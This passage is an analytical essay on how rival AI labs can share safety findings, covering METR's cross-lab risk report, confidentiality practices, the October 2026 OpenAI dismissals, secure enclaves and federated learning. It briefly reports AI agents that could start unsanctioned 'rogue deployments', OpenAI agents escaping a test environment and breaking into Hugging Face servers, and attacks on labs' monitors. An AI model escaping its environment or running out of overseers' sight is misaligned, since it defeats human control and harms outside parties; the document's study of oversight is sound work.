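METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their secrets METR could publish. METR then wrote a public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

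METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to stop.

Four rivals therefore showed one outsider the kind of text that Lab B hesitates to show Lab A. METR has no competing product, so the companies had much less to lose. According to the project list on its website, METR has also attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic each use to monitor their internal agents. This is the closest anyone has publicly come to the monitoring study.

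But the labs don't automatically learn from each other this way. METR (2026) describes a six-level confidentiality policy under which only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model. They refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves, and keep a secret copy of METR's code for each evaluation. Staff practise answering awkward questions, because even admitting that METR lacks access to one model could reveal whose model it has. Under these rules, a lesson from one lab may not reach the METR researchers working with another lab, let alone the other lab itself. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies in its public report.

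This secrecy makes coordination harder. METR wrote that the companies' staff put substantial effort into a process with "no established template", and the law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements. A second round should take less work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round that ran from August to October 2026.

The companies could also leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. Suppose 30% of companies have a serious problem, and half of those quietly withdraw. Among the companies that stay, the share with a problem is

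0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%,

so the industry looks much safer than it is. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth one left.

METR accepts no payment for this work, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, and it admits that its need for good relationships affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant. Still, in May 2026 it published a review finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

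An intermediary that holds several labs' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key to public models from a researcher's poorly protected server and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. In May, hackers probed METR's systems while a faulty database connection made some output from sensitive models accessible in principle. METR believes that nobody took any sensitive data, and it has since hired a head of security. The account would probably alarm a lab's lawyers, though a less honest evaluator would not have disclosed the incidents.

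Government institutes can do similar work. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and combined them in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. US officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, which is stronger protection than an NDA. But a company may not want to show its worst failures to a government that could regulate it.

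Some experiments are too large for most outside researchers to run. OpenAI describes running large worst-case tests itself and asking outside experts to review the methods and evidence, because few organisations outside the major labs had the necessary equipment. This takes fewer resources and reveals less than giving outsiders full access, but the experts can only check the tests that the company chose to run.

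### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even when organisations have an agreement, their employees still have to decide what to say in each meeting. In October 2026 three safety researchers at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs in a dispute over this kind of decision. Korbak and Balesni were listed first and second on the 41-author position paper on monitoring chains of thought.

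The dispute came after OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days between them on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on the week from July 7 to July 13. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, said that OpenAI had set the terms and limited the investigators to one week of data.

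By October 2 the press had reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later OpenAI confirmed that it had fired the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared.

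ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

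Parts of both accounts could be true. A researcher whose job is to talk to METR can still tell METR something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who have annoyed it. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful. The researchers themselves feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. Researchers may lose a very well-paid job for telling an evaluator too much, but they rarely get into trouble for telling it too little. If the rules are unclear, sensible people will share less than the company has officially agreed to. Labs could reduce this problem by listing in writing what staff may tell an evaluator without asking, much as the drug companies in eTOX sorted their data into classes.

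### Testing and training without seeing each other's secrets

Software can lower both barriers, though usually one at a time. The simplest kind is open-source testing tools, which save labs from adapting one company's tests to run on another's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute released one called Inspect in 2024, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers Hawk, METR's open-source platform. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses one AI model to hold long test conversations with another, and reported results for 14 models from several companies. With such a tool, a lab can test a rival's released models without negotiating anything, but it can't test unreleased ones.

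For the monitoring study, Lab A and Lab B could use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Lab A would send its monitor and Lab B would send its transcripts, both encrypted. Each lab would check a digital certificate showing that the machine was running the agreed program. The enclave would then decrypt the monitor and transcripts, run the monitor and release only the scores.

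Enclaves can fail if someone has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers showed they could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. A neutral organisation, rather than either lab, should therefore host the machine. The labs still have to agree on the program and check that it doesn't leak anything, which adds to the coordination cost.

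Rivals can train a model together without showing each other their data. From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including Novartis, Bayer, AstraZeneca and GSK, did this in a project called MELLODDY. Seven other partners, including the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Owkin and two universities, helped build and run it. The European Union and the companies shared the €18.4 million cost.

The ten companies wanted to use a molecule's structure to predict how it would behave in laboratory tests. Together they had more than 2.6 billion results on over 21 million molecules. They used federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own computers and sends out only changes to the model. The companies shared the first part of the model, which turned a molecule's structure into numbers. Each company added a private second part that used those numbers to predict its own test results, so its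 rivals couldn't see what it was testing for.

At each step, every company worked out how the shared part should change to fit its own data. It then disguised the change with random numbers that would cancel out when a central server added up all ten disguised changes. Suppose two companies have changes of 3 and 5 and have secretly agreed on the random number 40. The first sends 3 + 40 = 43 and the second sends 5 − 40 = −35. The server adds these to get the right total, 8, without receiving either company's actual change.

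If only two companies take part, however, the first can subtract its own 3 from the total and learn the other's change exactly, whereas with ten it learns only the sum of the other nine. The few frontier labs would therefore get weaker protection than the drug companies did, and two labs working alone would get none from this step.

All ten companies ended up with better models overall than they could train alone. The project reported that the models were about 4% better at sorting molecules into active and inactive ones, and 10% better at making confident predictions about new types of molecule. The improvements were much larger for tests of side effects and of how the body processes a drug. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

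These gains are modest for three years' work, but the project cost only about €1.8 million per company. MELLODDY shows that competitors can get some benefit from each other's data without reading it, but it didn't measure whether they developed safer drugs.

AI labs could train a monitor this way on several companies' examples of misbehaviour. They would have to agree on one design for the monitor and check that it didn't memorise passages from their transcripts. But neither federated learning nor an enclave would help much with the puzzling cases. To find out why the monitor missed something, a person has to read the text, and these methods protect secrets by preventing anyone from the other company from reading it.

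### Sharing part of a result

A lab can also wait until a secret matters less. In the earlier example, Lab A would gain $5 million by sharing its monitor with Lab B but lose $6 million to competition and $2 million to coordination. Suppose the gain halves every twelve months and the competitive loss every four. After *t* months, sharing the monitor brings Lab A, in millions of dollars,

5 × 2^(−*t*/12) − 6 × 2^(−*t*/4) − *K*.

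With *K* at 2, this never becomes positive. It comes closest after about eleven months, when Lab A would still lose roughly $0.2 million. If *K* is 1, sharing pays after a little more than four months. Delay lowers the exposure but not the coordination cost, so it may achieve nothing unless the labs also lower that cost. If the method's safety value fades as fast as its commercial value, waiting won't help.

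Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers is a delay of this kind, and it is better than never publishing. But when a paper describes a method that prevents serious accidents, the models that needed the method can be retired before the paper is published.

A lab can also publish a test and keep its training recipe secret. Rivals can then check whether their models have the problem the test detects, but must develop their own fix. Because published tests end up in training data, the lab could publish half of the scenarios and give the other half to an evaluator to keep private. If a rival's model passes 90% of the public scenarios and only 60% of the private ones, the rival has probably trained on the public ones, perhaps by accident.

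A company can also publish a redacted report and let an outsider read the full version. Anthropic did this with its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version. Readers still depend on what the outsider agreed to check. Anthropic's later report on AI-automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR noted that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

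Lending staff transfers know-how that nobody has written down. If Lab A sent an engineer to Lab B for three months, the two labs could work through puzzling cases in person. This would lower coordination costs more than any document could, but it would also expose more of both labs' secrets, because the engineer would have to share some of Lab A's methods to be useful and would return knowing a good deal about Lab B's models. The labs could keep the engineer off competing products for six months afterwards, though this would be expensive. No frontier labs have publicly swapped safety researchers. They have let METR's staff work in their offices, which provides some of the same benefit without the staff returning to a competitor.

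### Which barrier each arrangement lowers

| Arrangement | Main barrier it lowers | Effect on the other barrier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing agreement | Coordination cost | Some legal protection for secrets | Narrow categories and no duty to share |
| Common standards | Coordination cost | Little | Labs may miss the same flaws |
| Outside evaluator | Appropriation concern | Adds coordination | Findings may not reach other labs |
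| Open-source tests | Coordination cost | Little | Released models only |
| Secure enclave | Appropriation concern | Adds coordination | Nobody can read the puzzling cases |
| Federated learning | Appropriation concern | Adds coordination | Weak protection with few partners |
| Delayed publication | Appropriation concern | Little | Help may come too late |
| Test without training recipe | Appropriation concern | Little | Rivals still need a remedy |
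| Staff exchange | Coordination cost | Increases exposure | People can't forget what they learn |

A lab can make things worse by choosing an arrangement that addresses the wrong barrier. In the earlier example, Lab A would lose $0.8 million by sharing a warning about a new way around safeguards, almost entirely because of paperwork. A standing agreement that cut the coordination cost from $2 million to $0.5 million would turn that loss into a gain of $0.7 million. Sending the warning through a secure enclave would instead add work to guard information that needs little protection.

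The monitor, by contrast, needs an arrangement that reduces exposure, even if coordination costs more. Suppose an evaluator ran the study at its own facilities, which reduced the expected competitive loss from $6 million to $2 million but raised the coordination cost from $2 million to $2.5 million. Lab A would then gain $0.5 million instead of losing $3 million.

The unpublished training method is the hardest to make worth sharing, because it is both valuable to rivals and difficult to explain. Lending an engineer might cut the coordination cost from $7 million to $3 million, but it would also make the method easier to copy while it is still new. If Lab A waited to lend the engineer until the expected competitive loss had fallen to $1 million, the total cost would be $4 million, and sharing would pay as long as the method was still worth more than that to Lab A.
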